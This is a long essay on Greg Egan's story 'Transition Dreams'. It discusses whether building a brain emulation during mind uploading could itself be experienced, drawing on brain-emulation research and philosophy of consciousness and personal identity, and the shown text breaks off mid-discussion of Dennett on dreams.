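# Greg Egan's "Transition Dreams" and what a mind might experience while it is being uploaded

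## What happens in "Transition Dreams"?

"Transition Dreams" (1993), a short story by the Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan, is about mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind from a record of the brain and running the copy on a computer or in a robot. The narrator is 106 and has begun to fall ill too often, so he has decided to become a robot. An adviser at the company warns him that making the copy will cause him to have dreams, which he will not remember afterwards. Egan calls these transition dreams, and the idea behind them is that building a copy of a mind can itself be an experience.

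Uploading remains speculative, and writers have different procedures in mind. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sorts them by timing. A gradual upload replaces the brain piece by piece, an instant one scans the brain and starts the copy at once, and a delayed one leaves a gap between scanning the brain and starting the copy. He also sorts them by what happens to the original. A destructive upload destroys the brain, a nondestructive one preserves it, and a reconstructive one works from records of the person.

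Chalmers expects that destructive uploading may come first. Technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. If all went well, they would have an emulation, a running model that reproduces the workings of that particular brain. For gradual uploading, he imagines tiny devices that each attach to one neuron, learn to do what it does and then replace it, until no original neurons remain. The same devices might in principle upload a brain without destroying it. But his "holy grail" would be a way to image a living brain from outside in enough detail to record what single synapses do, and he saw no such technology on the horizon.

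Egan's fictional company uses something close to it. It fills the client's body with sugars that act as antifreeze and cools it to just below zero, until the fluids set into a kind of sweet glass. It then scans the brain, recording its structure in enough detail to rebuild its workings. The scan uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the effect that hospital MRI machines rely on. The cold stops the metabolism and sharpens the signal, which helps the scanner tell apart slightly different receptors at every synapse. In Chalmers's terms this is a delayed upload, but Egan never settles whether it is also a destructive one. NMR does not cut tissue, and nobody in the story mentions slicing up the brain or disposing of it. But nobody mentions reviving the old body either, and the narrator thinks of the process as a move from one body to another.

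The British magazine *Interzone* published the story in October 1993. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, lists two later appearances: in *Our Lady of Chernobyl*, a 1995 small-press collection, and in *Luminous*, a ten-story collection that Millennium published in London in 1998. Egan's own bibliography lists translations of *Luminous* into several languages, including Carlos Pavón's 2010 Spanish version.

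The robots also appear in Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), where humanity has divided into citizens, who live as software in virtual worlds; "gleisner" robots, who are software with bodies in the physical world; and "fleshers", who have stayed biological. In "Transition Dreams" the robots are still a product with a sales office. Older uploads, which the characters call Copies, ran on ten-tonne supercomputers in basements in Dallas and Tokyo and had only virtual surroundings. The narrator used to feel that joining them would be like being buried alive, but he changed his mind once uploads could have robot bodies and walk down a street.

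### The consultation

The story opens in the Gleisner Tower in Sydney, in the office of Caroline Bausch, a robot who is part counsellor and part saleswoman. She begins with a warning: "We can't tell you what your transition dreams will be like." The only certainty, she adds, is that her client will not remember them. All quotations from the story are translated back into English from *Luminoso* (1998), Pavón's Spanish translation of Egan.

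The narrator almost lets this pass, but then wonders how a brain chilled below zero could dream. He supposes that Bausch means some side effect of the anaesthetic, with neurons misfiring as his brain cools. She corrects him, explaining that the computer model will dream, not his brain.

She argues for this by asking what he already believes. He agrees that a program simulating a conscious brain is itself conscious. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. He also agrees, a little impatiently, that experience requires only a series of calculations on data structures that hold the same information as the brain's structure. This second statement is much stronger than the first, though he does not seem to notice. Once he has granted it, Bausch has most of her argument, because making a Copy is also a long series of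 calculations on data that represent a brain. Software builds a detailed map from NMR measurements of billions of cross-sections, then turns the map into a working model. The computer's memory passes through a few trillion intermediate states between being blank and holding the finished Copy, and most of them represent, wholly or partly, possible states of that same brain.

The narrator objects that none of these calculations is meant to imitate anything the brain does. They only prepare a program that will be conscious once it is running. Bausch replies that the purpose makes no difference. A sleeping brain shuffles its memories and produces an ordinary dream, and a patient has an experience when a surgeon pokes an electrode into the temporal lobe. She argues that the brain's complexity is all in its structure, so anyone who manipulates the structure is manipulating the stuff of consciousness.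 The narrator finds some sense in this, because fevers and LSD disturb the brain in ways that aren't very orderly, and they certainly produce experiences.

Bausch is least convincing when explaining how anyone can know about the dreams if nobody remembers them. She concedes that the mathematics of consciousness is barely out of its infancy, but says everything known so far strongly suggests that constructing a Copy has "subjective content". The narrator decides to trust her because the company has no reason to invent side effects. That is a fair reason to believe the company is being honest, but it gives him no evidence about the dreams.

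He then suggests ways of managing the problem, and she explains why each would fail. The company can't work out beforehand what he will dream, because any program that could reliably predict the dreams would have to experience them just as vividly, and the prediction would come too late to spare anyone. Even finding out how long the dreams would feel to the dreamer would require running a program that dreams them. Technicians can't watch the dreams and step in either, because watching would mean making more copies of the data, which would cause further dreams, and the monitoring software would need other software to monitor it, without end. Gleisner therefore builds each Copy by the shortest route it can find, with as little computation as possible.

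Uploaded people forget the dreams because the finished software is an exact copy of a brain in deep coma. When it wakes, it remembers only what the organic brain had experienced up to the scan, and the organic brain never had the dreams. Bausch went through the procedure herself, and her last memory before waking is of the anaesthetic. She says that, in a sense, she never had the dreams at all.

The narrator thinks it would have been kinder not to tell him about the dreams. Bausch answers that knowing the dream isn't real and won't last may help him while he is dreaming. He points out that she cannot say when this knowledge will become part of the half-built mind, or whether it will make any sense there. She admits this, and asks whether he thinks he could have dreamed the truth by chance if nobody had told him.

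### The night walk and the hospital

The narrator goes home to his wife, Alice, and a large vegetable garden in the suburb of Meadowbank. His scan is set for 10 July. Alice is more curious about the dreams than he is, and tries to work out how time could pass in one. The computer holds no data at the start of the process, and near the end, data from the real brain has filled in nearly everything, leaving little room for false memories. The dream should have the most room in between, so perhaps it runs inward from both ends and seems to finish in the middle. Or there may be two dreams, one of them running backwards, or even four, since the company first builds a map and then a model. The narrator says crossly that it is all theoretical, because he will wake up without having dreamed anything. Alice objects that the dreams will be thoughts and sensations as real as anything else the Copy feels.

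Unable to sleep, the narrator walks to an all-night supermarket opposite the station and buys a carton of milk. The shopkeeper, who remembers him as a child, has since spent time as a Copy in a virtual city, where he climbed a staircase to the moon. He tells the narrator that Copies had transition dreams whenever computers moved them about. On the way home, the narrator feels a pain in his chest and collapses within sight of his door.

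In hospital, the narrator tells the orderly pushing his trolley that he has paid Gleisner for a scan. The orderly says there is no payment on file. When the narrator protests that he signed the contracts that day, the orderly stuffs cotton dressings into his mouth. Somebody walks alongside, murmuring in Latin. The orderly then lectures him on transition dreams and tells him to look at the floor, where coils of coloured light are spinning off smaller versions of themselves.

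The lecture and the lights, more than the missing payment, lead the narrator to conclude that he is having his transition dream now. At first this comforts him, as Bausch said it might, because the robot will wake regardless and he will carry on with his life. But when he tries to picture that life, he can't. The garden belonged to his parents' house, which is long gone, and so is the supermarket. He cannot say where he really lived or whom he married. The orderly cheerfully tells him that "Alice" taught him at primary school. The orderly also says that no company would be stupid enough to tell a customer what Bausch told him in the interview, so the narrator must have worked it out for himself. He adds that there may be no Gleisner Corporation and no such thing as a computer copy of a brain.

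The narrator is lying on his back, looking up at a small rectangle of sky, while Alice and other mourners throw earth down on him. He had once feared that uploading would bury him alive like this. He tries to find a single true fact about the man who will wake up in the robot, but can't. Someone chants "ashes to ashes, coma to coma". In the last lines the coils of light return, and he compares them to pieces of a decaying brain that mistake their own destruction for thought, and death for something else entirely.

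Egan leaves room for a bleaker reading, in which there was no payment and no scan, and an old man is just dying. The cold throughout the story, from the frosty streets to the grave, fits a corpse as well as a body packed with antifreeze. The phrase "coma to coma" favours the transition dream, because it echoes the narrator's earlier description of the upload as a passage from comatose human to comatose machine. Only the orderly denies the payment, and he is part of the nightmare, so his denial doesn't settle the question. If Bausch's interview is also part of the dream, the narrator never had an expert's word for any of it, and her argument has to be judged on its merits.

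### What causes the dreams

In the story, Bausch attributes the dreams to intermediate states, pieces of a mind's data that computers store for a while and then delete. By her account, the dreams come from the computing done after the tissue is frozen and scanned, not from the freezing or the scan itself. They occur first when software turns the measurements into a map and again when it turns the map into a model. Bausch also says that finding out what the dreams contain means producing them. That explains why nobody can look at the dreams in advance, but it isn't a competing account of what causes them.

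The second explanation blurs what the shopkeeper says about a different situation, in which Copies that were already running moved between computers as demand and exchange rates shifted. Software cut them into billions of packets, sent these around the world by thousands of routes and reassembled them, on some days as often as ten times. The Copies noticed nothing, but the shopkeeper heard rumours that mathematicians had shown there were dreams both in the old version as the computer erased it and in the new one as it took shape elsewhere. Nobody could prevent this, since even a single machine moves its data around in memory hundreds of times a second.

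So deletion is only one of the changes that can cause a dream, and mere storage doesn't cause any. The shopkeeper extends Egan's original explanation to routine data handling. This makes the narrator glad that he waited for the robots, because he could not have borne a life with such episodes in it. The orderly goes further. He says that physical matter also has to carry a brain from one moment to the next, which must be at least as complicated as moving data, so fragments of mind are forming and dying in the air around everybody. Each speaker applies the same principle more widely than the last, and by the third it is hard to say what would not dream. A reader may take that as a revelation or as a sign that the principle was flawed from the start.

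### How reviewers read it

Most reviewers gave the story only a line or two in their reviews of *Luminous*. Damien Broderick (1999), in *Re: Egan*, posted to the Extropians mailing list, strongly recommended the collection but called "Transition Dreams" the slightest thing in it. He credited Egan with handling ideas about uploading that other writers were only then catching up with. But he considered the story "a neat horror story with mild philosophical implications, but that's all", and thought it made no advance on "Learning to Be Me", Egan's 1990 story about a device in the skull that learns to imitate its owner's brain. Christian Sauvé, in *Luminous, Greg Egan*, put it among the less successful pieces. He thought it was an interesting horror story in the manner of Philip K. Dick, whose characters often cannot tell whether their world is real, but felt that it "dragged on".

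Both descriptions fit the second half, where the narrator's world falls apart. They fit the consultation less well, because it is nearly all argument, and that argument would be equally strong or weak if the narrator had woken safely in his robot body the next morning. Bruce Gillespie, in *SF Commentary* in 2010, liked the story better than either of them did. He had trouble remembering the pieces in *Luminous* separately because they were so even in quality, but he named "Transition Dreams" first among the four he particularly liked.

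## Could making a copy of a mind be an experience in itself?

Without the sales talk, Bausch's case for transition dreams rests on three premises:

1. A computation organised like a working brain has experiences.
2. Making a copy of a mind involves computations organised in that way.
3. No shortcut avoids them.

If all three premises are true, making the copy is an experience for someone or something. But the argument works only if "organised like a working brain" means the same thing in both premises that use it. The narrator accepts the first premise because he is thinking of a finished program, whose simulated neurons fire and affect one another. Bausch then applies that premise to computer memory that is filling up with a description of a brain. A description can include every synapse without any simulated neurons firing, so much depends on what the computers would be doing during the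 copying.

### From preserved brain to running model

Egan's scanner is still fiction, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would try to emulate a brain now. It distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The report leaves aside whether any step would feel like something, but it makes fairly clear which steps involve anything like brain activity.

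The work would start while the person was alive, and the only experiences at this stage would be the person's own. Researchers would record as much brain activity as they could, because a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to determine how each neuron behaves. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and recordings of single neurons in humans come from tiny volumes of brain tissue in hospital patients.

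Technicians would then fix the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections, often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Neurons in fixed tissue don't fire, and the tissue can be stored until it is scanned. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) argued for preserving brains first and uploading them later, which makes sense only if a mind can stop altogether and start again. The images of one human brain would be static data, taking up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

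In the next step, tracing, software lines up the sections and follows each neuron's branches from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This takes a huge amount of computing and is the nearest real equivalent of the map-making in the story, but the calculations concern where one cell ends and another begins. The software adds each stretch of nerve fibre to the map because of what the microscope recorded, and no simulated neuron has caused anything to happen. The electrodes and fevers mentioned in the consultation don't support Bausch's argument here, because both disturb a brain that is already running.

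Modellers would also have to estimate the properties of the cells. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Methods that label particular molecules can supply some of this information. A modeller might simulate neurons one at a time to check that each responds correctly, which would be neural activity of a sort, though only in one cell at a time.

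Calibration is the first step that computes anything like a whole brain at work. Modellers run a trial version of the emulation, compare its firing with recordings, change the settings and run it again until it behaves like the original. This step is hard to avoid because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, very different settings can produce the same recorded activity. Modellers also keep some recordings back to test whether the model can predict activity that they didn't use to tune it. Much of this could be done on single cells or small circuits, but at some point somebody has to run the whole emulation to see what it does.

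The next step is to set the starting state. Fixed tissue doesn't record the voltage in every cell at the last living moment, so modellers would have to choose plausible values. Entering these values doesn't simulate any brain activity. But modellers often run a simulation until its activity settles and then discard that part of the run, which with a whole brain would be another candidate for a transition dream. After that, the emulation runs for good and can remember any experiences it has.

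As an invented example, suppose that calibration takes 1,000 trial versions, each running for 10 simulated seconds. That would make about 2.8 hours of fragmentary activity. If a tenth of a second per trial were enough, the total would be under two minutes. Each trial would begin from its own starting state with no trace of the one before, so the 2.8 hours would consist of a thousand separate ten-second episodes rather than one long dream.

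The trials would also differ in quality. In a badly tuned model, the neurons might not fire at all, or they might all fire together as in a seizure. People usually lose consciousness in seizures that spread across the whole brain. The last few trials would be almost indistinguishable from the finished emulation, so if any trials are experiences, these are the most likely to be. In the story, Alice guesses that the dream has the most scope in the middle of the process, but any experiences during calibration would be clearest near the end.

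Any such experiences would probably also be duller than Egan's transition dreams. To compare a trial with a recording, modellers have to give the model the same input the person had. The trial mind might therefore go through the same ten seconds of a laboratory session over and over, with something different wrong each time.

Nobody can do this for a human being yet. Researchers traced the roughly 300 neurons of a worm by hand in the 1980s, and needed nearly 40 more years to map the 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells in it. Computers have run models approaching the human brain in size, but these used much simplified neurons and weren't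 based on any real person's wiring.

### Would a trial run feel like anything?

So the second premise is true of trial runs and probably false of the map-making that Bausch has in mind. The first premise is harder to test because nobody has what Chalmers calls a "consciousness meter". He argues for it using gradual uploading. If each device does exactly what its neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes, and they go on claiming to be conscious. If experience disappeared during the process, it would have to go suddenly or fade. A sudden disappearance would mean that replacing a single neuron ended it. Fading would mean that somebody could, for instance, lose all colour from their vision while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes, as a functionalist would expect, that experience continues throughout the upload.

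This is a good argument that a finished emulation would be conscious, but it is less clear how far it applies to the trials. Chalmers assumes that every part duplicates the behaviour of the part it replaces, and a half-calibrated model by definition fails that condition. So his reasoning covers the last trials reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to the early ones or to a map under construction, which has no behaviour to compare.

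The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise. He distinguished simulating a process from duplicating it. A computer model of digestion digests nothing, however accurate it is, and he saw no reason to expect a model of a brain to produce consciousness. He thought brains do so through their particular biological powers, which a program that only manipulates symbols lacks. Chalmers agrees that "a simulated rainstorm is not wet", but he points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Only some properties carry over into a simulation, and Searle's examples can't show whether consciousness does. They do show that an accurate simulation doesn't necessarily have the properties of what it simulates, so a functionalist needs something like the gradual replacement argument to show that a simulated brain would be conscious.

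Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that the parts taken separately cannot account for. Consciousness therefore depends on the hardware, and a conventional computer has much the same physical circuits whether it is running a spreadsheet or simulating a brain. On this theory, those circuits are so poorly integrated that the computer's consciousness is negligible at most. A chip whose physical connections were laid out like a brain's might be conscious.

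Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, is also sceptical. Mortal computation is computation that cannot be separated from the particular hardware running it. Wang argues that consciousness depends on dissipative processes, which use up energy in a specific physical system, and that copying the system's structure cannot carry them over. Wang allows that an upload could be conscious but argues that the consciousness would then belong to the upload and not to the original person, which is a point about identity.

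None of these theories has won general agreement, and anyone who chooses one because it rules out the dreams may have to give up the robot's consciousness as well. If Searle is right, the narrator has no dreams to fear, but the robot won't be conscious either. The same is true under integrated information theory if the robot's mind runs on an ordinary computer. However, if integrated information theory is correct, a company could do all the calibration on conventional machines, where nothing would be felt, and then load the result into a robot with brainlike chips. The client would wake up conscious after a construction process that involved no experience. For a functionalist, changing the hardware would make no difference to what is felt during the trial runs, because they would have the same organisation on either kind.

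### Could a shortcut skip the experience?

Bausch tells the narrator that any program able to predict his dreams would have to dream them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has written a fable in which somebody seems to get around this. In Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn wants a human to suffer many times over and believes that simulated suffering is as good as the real kind. It begins by calculating the human's quantum state moment by moment. This is exhausting, so it looks for an easier way and finds one in standard quantum mechanics. It rewrites the human's state as a sum of states that each have a definite energy:

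ψ(t) = Σ cₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ) |n⟩

Here |n⟩ is a state with energy Eₙ, cₙ is a complex number giving its weight in the sum, ħ is a physical constant, and t is the time. Each weight rotates at a rate that depends on the energy of its state. Once the djinn has found the energy states and the weights, it can set t to 60 seconds and get the human's state a minute from now, without working out the states in between.

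Then the djinn starts to worry. If it computes only a tenth of the moments, does the human suffer a tenth as much? Would a single moment count, if in that moment the human remembered suffering? Finding the energy states was the hard part of the work, but it only re-describes the same physics, so it seems an odd place for pain to begin. Perhaps the suffering already existed when the djinn chose an equation and a starting state. But then merely imagining a slightly different starting state, one that leads to great happiness, would make somebody happy, and Aguirre leaves the djinn with no answer to the puzzle.

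The fable shows that predicting a mind's later state without computing the earlier ones is not a contradiction. If experience requires each state to bring about the next, as many functionalists would say, the djinn's method is painless. The human's state at 60 seconds includes memories of a minute that was never computed. The method could not be used in practice. The number of dimensions in the fable's state space would take more than 10²⁹ digits to write out, and the djinn manages only with a magical material that can perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. For a brain emulation on a real computer, nobody knows a general way to find the final state of a run without computing the states before it.

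*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) approaches the same problem differently. Paul Durham makes a Copy of himself to experiment on. The software greatly simplifies the Copy's surroundings. It calculates a painting in detail only while the Copy is looking at it, and fakes the taste of toast with rough rules. It simplifies the brain far less, representing every neuron. In a later experiment, Durham tries to skip parts of the Copy's mental life. The software jumps the Copy's mind ten seconds ahead, then computes the missing states in reverse order. The Copy notices nothing unusual, and comes to suspect that experience depends only on the pattern of states, not on cause and effect inside the computer.

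That conclusion would greatly help Bausch's case, because if the pattern is enough, a series of files representing possible brain states could be an experience even though no neurons are firing in the half-built map. But the experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Almost thirteen years after *Permutation City* appeared, Egan conceded in his FAQ on the novel that leaping over the ten seconds without computing the states between would almost certainly be impossible. The computer would therefore have to run through those states in the normal order first to find out where the ten seconds ended. The Copy could have had its whole experience during that first pass. Computing the states again backwards might add nothing, and the Copy's memories would be the same either way.

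So skipping ahead in a running mind is probably impossible. But the third premise also requires that nobody can build the copy without trial runs, which is an open engineering question. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to study worms, fish and flies until they can work out how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. Nobody can do this reliably yet. If it ever worked well enough, a company could read most of a client's settings off the preserved tissue, and calibration might be reduced to a few short checks or become unnecessary. Gradual uploading could also avoid running a trial version of the whole mind, since each device could learn from its own neuron inside a living brain.

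### The jewel

In his earlier story "Learning to Be Me", Egan imagined a copy made entirely by calibration. Everyone has a small computer in their skull, called the jewel, that receives the same sensations as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel slightly whenever they differ. The teacher samples only certain critical neurons, but mathematicians have put limits on the resulting error. After decades of this, usually in their early thirties, most people have surgeons give the jewel control of the body and discard the brain.

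If the first premise is true, making a jewel is an experience, because the jewel is a working mind from early childhood onwards. Yet it has no dreams of its own while the teacher works. It sees what the brain sees, thinks what the brain thinks, and takes itself for the person. At 28, the narrator finds that he can't control his hands. He means to order apples but watches himself order pineapples. At first he thinks the jewel has taken over, but then he realises that he is the jewel, that the teacher has broken down, and that his body has never obeyed him. Until then, the teacher's corrections had kept his wishes in line with what the brain was making the body do.

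The comparison suggests that calibration need not feel strange. What an emulation experiences while engineers adjust it depends on its input and on how far it has drifted from the original. A copy that receives the same sensory input as a living brain, with constant small corrections, would have an ordinary day. The trial versions of a frozen client, however, would start out as inaccurate copies, and their only input would be whatever the engineers had on file.

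The jewel also makes it hard to say which trial would be the first to have experiences. As a teenager, the narrator argues that the small errors in the teacher's sampling are what separate a jewel from a human being. His girlfriend Eva asks whether a jewel with half the error rate would then be halfway between human and machine. He has no answer, and argues instead that living neurons contain more than the jewel's switches can copy. Brain researchers still debate a version of this second argument, because nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Eva's question also applies to a series of trials that each come slightly closer to the original. If the last trial has experiences and the first has none, the change may not come from any single correction.

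## Whose dream is it, and does it matter if it is forgotten?

If the dreams do occur, they might belong to the man who goes in for the scan, to the robot that wakes up afterwards, or to a third subject who exists only while the dream lasts. The narrator never settles on one of these. In Bausch's office he worries about the dreams as something that will happen to him. At home he tells Alice that he will wake up without having dreamed anything, which makes sense only if the dreamer is somebody else or if forgotten dreams don't count.

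### The man, the dreamer and the robot

The answer depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers describes biological theories, which require the brain or the organism to survive intact, and psychological theories, which require the right sort of continuity between mental states. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. Another question in the survey concerned a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Supporters of the psychological view favoured calling this survival rather than death by 67 percent to 22, while supporters of the biological view favoured calling it death by 70 percent to 12.

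On a biological view, the transition dream isn't the man's, because his brain is frozen or gone while the computer is working. The robot isn't him either. Broderick took roughly this position in 1996, three years before he reviewed *Luminous*, when he wrote that he would refuse a lethal injection even in exchange for a hundred perfect copies of himself. Anyone who agrees with him has a strong reason to refuse the upload, but no selfish reason to fear the dream.

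If identity follows the body, the dream could be the robot's only if the company builds the model in the robot's own processor. The dream would then be something like an experience from the robot's infancy, which it lived through but can't recall. If the company builds the model on a factory machine and then loads it into the robot, the dreamer and the robot have different bodies.

The psychological view is harder to apply. Dilip Ninan's *Williams on the self and the future* (2021) gives a standard definition. A person at one time is psychologically connected to a person at a later time if their beliefs, desires, apparent memories and character traits are similar, and the later states depend on the earlier ones in the right causal way. Psychological continuity is a chain of such connections, so an old woman can be continuous with a girl whose life she has mostly forgotten.

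Suppose the company scans the man on Monday, the dream happens on Wednesday, and the robot wakes on Friday. The scan gives the dreamer at least some of the man's memories and the robot all of them. But nothing the dreamer thinks or feels on Wednesday reaches the robot, which wakes as though the scan had just happened.

This is awkward for anyone who says that the man is both the dreamer and the robot. If the dreamer is the man, and the man is the robot, then the dreamer is the robot, even though the robot carries on from a point before the dreamer existed. People accept something similar in ordinary life. A drinker who blacks out may remember the early evening but nothing that happened at two in the morning, and people still think he was the same person at two. However, the drinker has one brain throughout, and it goes on changing from the state it was in at two.

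A defender of the psychological view could point out that in Egan's procedure the robot is built from the intermediate data, so its memory of the man's childhood may have passed through the dreamer on its way from the scan. That is a kind of causal link, but it carries only what the man already had. The link is even weaker in calibration, where a trial passes on only a set of corrected settings. Chalmers regards an unbroken stream of consciousness as an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues, but no such stream connects the dreamer to the robot.

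The upload makes more sense as a case of branching. Chalmers imagines a nondestructive upload that leaves two conscious beings with the same past, BioDave and DigiDave. They can't both be identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, and they already have different thoughts. He borrows a solution from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed a person whose brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. Parfit suggested that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but stands in a special relation to both, which he called relation R. On his view, this kind of psychological continuity is what matters in survival, even without identity.

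Applied to the story, this view gives the man on Monday reason to care about both branches. If he looks forward to the robot's life because it will continue his own psychology, he should also dread any pain the dreamer feels, although perhaps less if the dreamer's memories are badly scrambled. A thousand calibration trials would give him a thousand short branches to worry about. Bausch says in a sense she never had her own dreams, and on this view she is right. But that shouldn't comfort her client, because he is still at the point before the branches split.

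Other philosophers deal with branching by saying that a person survives as their closest continuer, the later being most closely related to them. If the man's frozen brain is intact, it is presumably the closest, and the dream isn't his. If the scan destroyed the brain, the half-built model may be the closest thing to him that exists on Wednesday. So whether the man would feel the dreamer's pain could depend on whether a technician had discarded a frozen brain in another room. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way, and the objection seems even stronger when the issue is who feels a pain.

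The remaining possibility is that the dreamer is a short-lived third subject. This is the most natural description, because the dreamer has the man's memories but won't survive in the robot. The orderly talks about "a billion fragmentary minds forming and dying" around any coherent self, a passage Jo Lindsay Walton quotes in an essay on dreams in *Strange Horizons*. Walton wonders how an economist would estimate the utility of selling a Pepsi to these minds. A mind that exists for a few seconds could get little benefit from a drink, but it might still be in pain.

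Bausch's one comfort is that the dream won't last. If the dreamer is a third subject, that comfort is mistaken, because his life ends when the dream does, and the future he looks forward to when he cheers himself up in the hospital is somebody else's.

### Should he fear pain he will forget?

Forgetting the dreams may not make them less serious, though Bausch mentions it as if it did. Parfit (1984) described a case that raises this doubt in *Rationality and Time*, and he also used it in *Reasons and Persons*. A patient needs a completely safe but very painful operation. He has to co-operate with the surgeon, so he can't have an anaesthetic, and afterwards the hospital gives him a drug that removes his memories of the last few hours. He wakes up in bed, unsure whether he has had the operation. His nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which one he is. Either he suffered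 for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today.

Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours yesterday. Parfit used the case to show that people care more about future pain than past pain, even if the past pain was much worse. The drug makes the comparison fair, since nobody remembers future pain either. He also argued that the drug doesn't remove the patient's reason to be concerned about an operation still to come. If it did, a man who knew he was about to die would have no reason to mind learning that his death would be painful, because he wouldn't remember that either.

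The narrator is like the patient still awaiting the operation, and Bausch is like the one who had it yesterday. Her calm is natural, and she might be just as calm if her dreams had been atrocious. He can infer from her good spirits that the procedure leaves no lasting distress, but not whether he has anything to fear.

In Parfit's case, though, the patient keeps his memories while he is in pain and loses them later, whereas the dreamer in the story has already lost much of his past. Parfit mentioned that some writers consider a "double dose of amnesia" as good as an anaesthetic. On their view, someone who will have no memories while he suffers, and no memory of the suffering afterwards, needn't be concerned about it. Parfit called this view controversial and didn't need to settle it.

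The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, had given a good reason to reject it. He asks the reader to imagine being in somebody's power and hearing that he will be tortured tomorrow. His captor adds that by then he will have forgotten the warning, then that he will have forgotten everything else, then that he will have false memories in place of his own, and finally that these will be copied from another living person's brain. None of this is a comfort, because it sounds like being tortured after going mad. Williams suggested that the fear rests on the principle that a person can feel pain in any psychological state except one that rules out pain altogether, such as unconsciousness, so what he believes about his past makes no difference to whether he can feel it.

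Williams limited this claim to pain. A man who is terrified of heights has reason to dread being on a mountain, but less reason if he will have lost the phobia by the time he gets there. Much of what Egan's dreamer suffers likewise depends on his state of mind. Being buried alive is horrible for him because he thinks it is really happening, and losing Alice is horrible because he thinks he had been married to her. The pain in his chest, however, would hurt whatever he believed.

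Williams also showed how different the same events can look from outside. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that exchanges their memories and characters. One of the people who come out will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and A and B each choose beforehand, on selfish grounds, who should get which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. That person will remember making A's choice and complain that it was ignored. This makes it look as though A has moved into B's body and should fear only what happens to that body.

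But the captor's announcement describes one half of this exchange. Williams shows this in six steps. A loses his memory; then his character also changes; then he acquires invented memories; then the invented memories happen to fit B; then they come from B's brain, which is left as it was; and finally B receives A's memories as well. If A has reason to fear the torture after the first step, it is hard to find a later step where he could stop fearing it. The last step doesn't change what happens to A's body. Williams said he wasn't at all clear which choice A should make, and he found this disturbing.

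He concluded that people imagining the case from the inside expect to stay with their body. On that view the narrator needn't fear the dream, since it happens in a computer and his body feels nothing. Ninan disagrees, using a variation in which the captor tells the captive that he will wake in a strange body with all his memories, and that this new body will be tortured. The captive would be frightened of that, too. So people imagining the case from the inside can expect either to stay in the old body or to leave it, although the physical and psychological facts are the same. Ninan thinks this supports what Parfit called the simple view, that facts about who is who don't depend on physical or psychological continuity. He doesn't claim that the simple view is true, only that imagining the case in the first person favours it.

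The narrator could therefore easily picture himself as the dreamer, but he could picture himself as many other people too, and that doesn't make their pain his. Williams shows only that if the dreamer is the narrator, neither the scrambled memories nor the later forgetting gives him a reason to stop worrying. There may also be no fact about whether the dreamer is him. Williams thought this would be no help to the person concerned. Someone who expects one of five people to get hurt can be partly afraid, because it will turn out either to be him or not. If it will never turn out either way, he can't sensibly fear the pain or dismiss it, and he can't expect to feel half of it.

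Some people have argued online about a cruder version of the narrator's choice. An all-powerful being reveals that all life on Earth will end tomorrow, and offers a button that will upload whoever presses it to a safe place, where they will be effectively immortal. The upload will remember everything up to the press of the button. But the process distorts the original's sense of time, so before it finishes, the original will experience what feels like a thousand years of the most intense agony. The person who proposed this had trouble accepting that an upload would really be him, and hoped the example would show why.

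Several people said they would press it. One considered both the body and the upload to be himself, and expected to regret the decision deeply as the body and be enormously grateful for it as the upload. Another thought the survivors might found a holiday in honour of their own sacrifice. Someone else thought that a thousand years was a small part of an immortal life, and that not having to remember the pain would reduce its effect. A more cautious person said the choice depended on whether agony followed by immortality was better than dying tomorrow, and then on having the nerve. One person would have given the same answer if the original had dissolved painlessly and the upload had suffered the thousand years, so for that person the example wasn't testing identity.

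In this example the original suffers, in the same body and with memory intact, and no intermediate state feels anything. Whoever presses the button can be sure that the agony will be theirs, but may doubt whether the immortality will be. Egan's narrator is confident that he will be the robot, but has to wonder whether the pain will be his. Parfit's argument about the dying man applies directly to the button, because the original will die without remembering the agony as something that is over. The reply about reduced effects applies only from the upload's point of view.

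### Was there anything to forget?

All of this assumes that a forgotten dream was an experience. In *Reporting dream experience*, the philosopher Jennifer Windt (2013) asks whether it is like something to dream, or only like something to remember dreams after waking. Daniel Dennett (1976), in *Are Dreams Experiences?*, had described how the second could be true. The sleeping brain might compose a story unconsciously and store it in memory, as if loading a cassette. On waking, the person would seem to remember living through it, though they never did. This would explain dreams that seem to build up to the sound of the alarm clock, since the brain could compose the story after the alarm went off.

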